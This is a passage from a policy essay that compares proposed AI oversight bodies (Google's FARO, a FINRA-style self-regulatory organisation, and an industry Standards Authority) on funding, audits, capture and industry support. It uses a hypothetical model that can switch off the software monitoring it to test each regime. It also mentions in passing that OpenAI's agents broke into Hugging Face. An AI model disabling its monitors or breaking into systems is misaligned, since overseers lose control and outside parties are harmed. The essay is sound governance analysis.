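An AI body would have far fewer members than FINRA but would need expensive engineers and a lot of computing power. If suppliers sold $400 billion of computing a year, a 0.1% charge on those sales would raise $400 million. That would pay for 150 engineers at $1 million each and leave $250 million for everything else.

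If developers paid the same $400 million in proportion to their revenue, a company with 40% of the revenue would contribute $160 million. A charge on computing avoids this dependence on a single developer and also applies to foreign companies that run their models on American machines.

However, some computing suppliers also develop AI. Google sells computing and builds Gemini, so Thomas's charge wouldn't separate the payer from the regulated company as fully as it seems to. The law would set a minimum and a maximum rate, and the SRO would choose its budget within those limits, with the supervisor's approval. If the limits were 0.05% and 0.15%, the budget could be anywhere from $200 million to $600 million. That range would give large suppliers a lot to lobby over, and they could lobby the supervisor as well as the board. A narrower range would reduce their influence but make it harder to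 expand testing quickly.

Nguyen and colleagues compare industry money for evaluators with the fees that bond issuers pay to rating agencies. The comparison fits Google's plan best, because under FARO each developer would hire and pay its own auditor. A compulsory charge paid into a common fund removes most of the pressure on auditors to please the developers they audit, as the experiment in Gujarat suggests. The industry as a whole would still want easier standards, so Nguyen and colleagues would keep its money away from the people who write them, but they don't say which donors or public budgets would pay instead.

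### A flaw found a week before release

Larkfield plans to release a new model next Monday. Today an auditor discovers that the model can switch off the software that monitors it.

Under Google's FARO, Larkfield has hired Pell as its auditor. Pell probably wouldn't learn of the flaw from a fixed set of documents, though one of them might mention a failed test. Larkfield is entitled to respond and draw up a plan before the report becomes final, which could easily take more than a week. Meanwhile, it can release the model if it attests that it followed its own framework. Google doesn't say whether FARO could reject the attestation or hold the model back, so Larkfield is the only party that clearly can delay the release. Pell's report will go only to FARO, and the confidentiality rule bars Pell from telling anyone else what it found, even if Larkfield never asks it to keep quiet.

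Under Thomas's SRO, the auditor is an examiner on the SRO's staff. If the compulsory tests cover monitoring, the model has failed and Larkfield can't release it on Monday. If they don't, the examiner has to show that Larkfield broke some other rule. Larkfield can dispute this through a settlement process, then appeal to the board, the supervisor and a federal court. Thomas doesn't say whether Larkfield has to delay the release during the dispute. The supervisor can also act against Larkfield directly, but Thomas expects it to suspend models mainly after release.

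Larkfield can't dismiss this examiner or edit the report. The examiner's own managers might suppress the finding, perhaps because the board dislikes confrontation, but the supervisor can inspect the SRO and punish it for failing to enforce its rules. The public might never learn of the flaw, because Thomas does not require the SRO to publish its findings.

Under the Standards Authority, Larkfield is a member and Pell is a certified auditor. Unless the founders give the Authority some enforcement power, only Larkfield can delay the release. Larkfield can silence Pell through their contract, and the Authority might do so by threatening to withdraw Pell's certificate. But the Authority could also protect Pell by certifying only auditors whose contracts let them publish their conclusions, and by requiring members to report a flaw like this one as a safety incident. The founders could adopt these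 rules on the first day without government approval.

In any of these cases the government might use export controls, as it did in June, but it would first have to learn of the flaw. FARO's federal supervisor is more likely to hear of it in time than officials with no connection to the Standards Authority.

### Objections to self-regulation

Many critics start from FINRA's record. Senator Elizabeth Warren has accused it of favouring the brokers who pay for it over the investors it should protect. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, said that its fines are too low and that some large brokers find them cheaper than compliance. FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokers as "restricted" but labelled none in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises law firms in securities cases, thought at least 13 deserved the label. Kahn, who collects these complaints, concludes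 that FINRA may not be the best model but could be the closest thing available under the current administration.

Thomas replies that any regulator can be captured, and that AI companies already influence policy through lobbying that the public can't see. An SRO would replace some of that lobbying with published proposals and a comment period. Finance has had nearly a century of scandals to learn from, and the SEC has repeatedly concluded that SROs' expertise and lower cost outweigh their faults. This is a fair defence of a supervised SRO, but it offers little support for the Standards Authority, which has no supervisor to publish its proposals or hear objections to them.

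Others think a voluntary body is too weak. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio understood the practical case for Hassabis's plan but wanted both a precise route to compulsory rules and independent audits of whether companies met the standards. Bill Gates has said self-regulation is not enough for AI, and Stan also lists the former Meta executive Nick Clegg among the critics. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic Want Outside AI Safety Checks* (2026) asks who would choose the watchdogs if companies build the oversight themselves.

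Hassabis answers that compulsory testing "could quickly follow" once the tests work. His answer would be more convincing with a deadline. Congress could, for example, put the burden on whoever wanted to delay by making the tests compulsory after 12 months unless the supervisor explained publicly why they weren't ready.

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an interviewer on *Scaling Laws* pressed Google's Kent Walker on whether more drastic measures were needed, such as a power to shut models down (Frazier and Walker, 2026). Walker replied that FARO would add to secret testing by government agencies, not replace it, and that light regulation would keep American models ahead. The interviewer also raised the suspicion that large companies want a regulator in order to keep out smaller ones. Walker agreed that the board and its incentives needed care, then argued for standards based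 on evidence. He didn't explain what would stop established companies from choosing standards that suited them.

A different complaint is that FARO would be too narrow. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* argues that Google is helping to define what counts as an AI problem. FARO would deal with cyberattacks and weapons, while issues like children's use of chatbots would stay under existing laws with some amendments. Google reasons that different dangers need different rules, and a small technical body would probably do a poor job of protecting children. Still, the companies would choose which of their products the new regulator could examine.

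### Which companies want it

Hassabis's plan drew praise from people who rarely agree. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed it, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk called it thoughtful. David Sacks, who advises President Trump on technology and usually opposes regulation, preferred it to direct government regulation. A strict version might lose that support, because Sacks had said that calls for government approval of models were helping Chinese competitors, and a compulsory pass under Hassabis's plan could amount to government approval.

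Meta is the best-known opponent. Mark Zuckerberg reportedly advised Trump against a standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). Any company outside the three founders has reason for concern, since its rivals would write the tests that its customers might come to expect. To address this, Thomas proposes elections for the industry seats, an independent majority, and a comment period in which newcomers and their investors can object to unfair rules. The Standards Authority could adopt all of these voluntarily. So far it hasn't said whether Meta could join on equal terms.

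It is also unclear why the companies need board seats at all. Thomas concedes that Congress could in theory give a government agency the same money, speed and expertise, but says that it never has, and that it won't let civil servants earn $1 million a year. The PCAOB is at least a partial counterexample, since it pays far more than the civil service without giving audit firms control of its board. But the SEC recently replaced most of that board, and Thomas would say that a board the government can't dismiss is meant to prevent this.
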